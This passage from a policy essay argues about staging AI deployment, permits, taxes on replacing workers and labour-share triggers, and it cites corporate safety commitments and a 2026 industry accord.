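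A company that sets its own deployment rule can also change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. None of the three steps concerns who receives the income from AI.

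In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter that listed deeper inequality among the technology's risks and asked for the freedom to report dangers without retaliation. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The auditors could in principle also report how many jobs a company's customers were replacing with AI, and a regulator could use those reports as a trigger, but the companies have not agreed to this.

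### The case against staging

Delay harms some people, who may be poorer or sicker than those whose jobs it protects. For this reason, modest, temporary taxes on replacing workers do better than a general pause in the economic models in the previous section. A permit system could also exempt uses that displace nobody, such as reading scans in a district with no radiologist. Officials would sometimes misjudge which uses qualify, but the system would delay fewer benefits than a ban on the model.

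Permits also favour large firms, which can more easily afford them. A $2 million application would cost a company with sales of $10 billion 0.02 per cent of its revenue, but it would cost one with sales of $10 million 20 per cent. Exempting small firms would help competition but open a large loophole, since a small firm that runs on AI can take customers from an employer of thousands. Auctioning permits for short periods would at least stop established companies from receiving a valuable right for free. I don't expect any design to entirely remove the conflict between limiting deployment and protecting competition, though a tax on replacing workers avoids most of the paperwork.

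Staged deployment also gives opponents time to organise, and as with advance notice, some may fight before they lose their leverage. But organisation can also make violence less likely, because a union can sign an agreement on its members' behalf. The American dockworkers used the time to win a contract. A more serious danger may be that firms that gain from an early stage will block the next one.

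The hardest objection to answer is that slow change can hide dispossession. If labour's share of income fell by one percentage point a year from 54 per cent, no single year would look like a crisis, but the share would be 24 per cent after thirty years. A trigger that responded only to sudden falls would never go off, and the absence of riots would look like success. The apprenticeship system that followed slavery in the British colonies looked similarly orderly.

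A government could guard against this by setting some triggers at fixed levels, such as a labour share of 50 per cent, instead of watching only the rate of change. It could also delay each stage until the public fund had bought the stake planned for it. Both rules would need support from people who stood to lose by them, so the best time to adopt them is while employers still need workers and nobody is sure which companies will end up with the profits.
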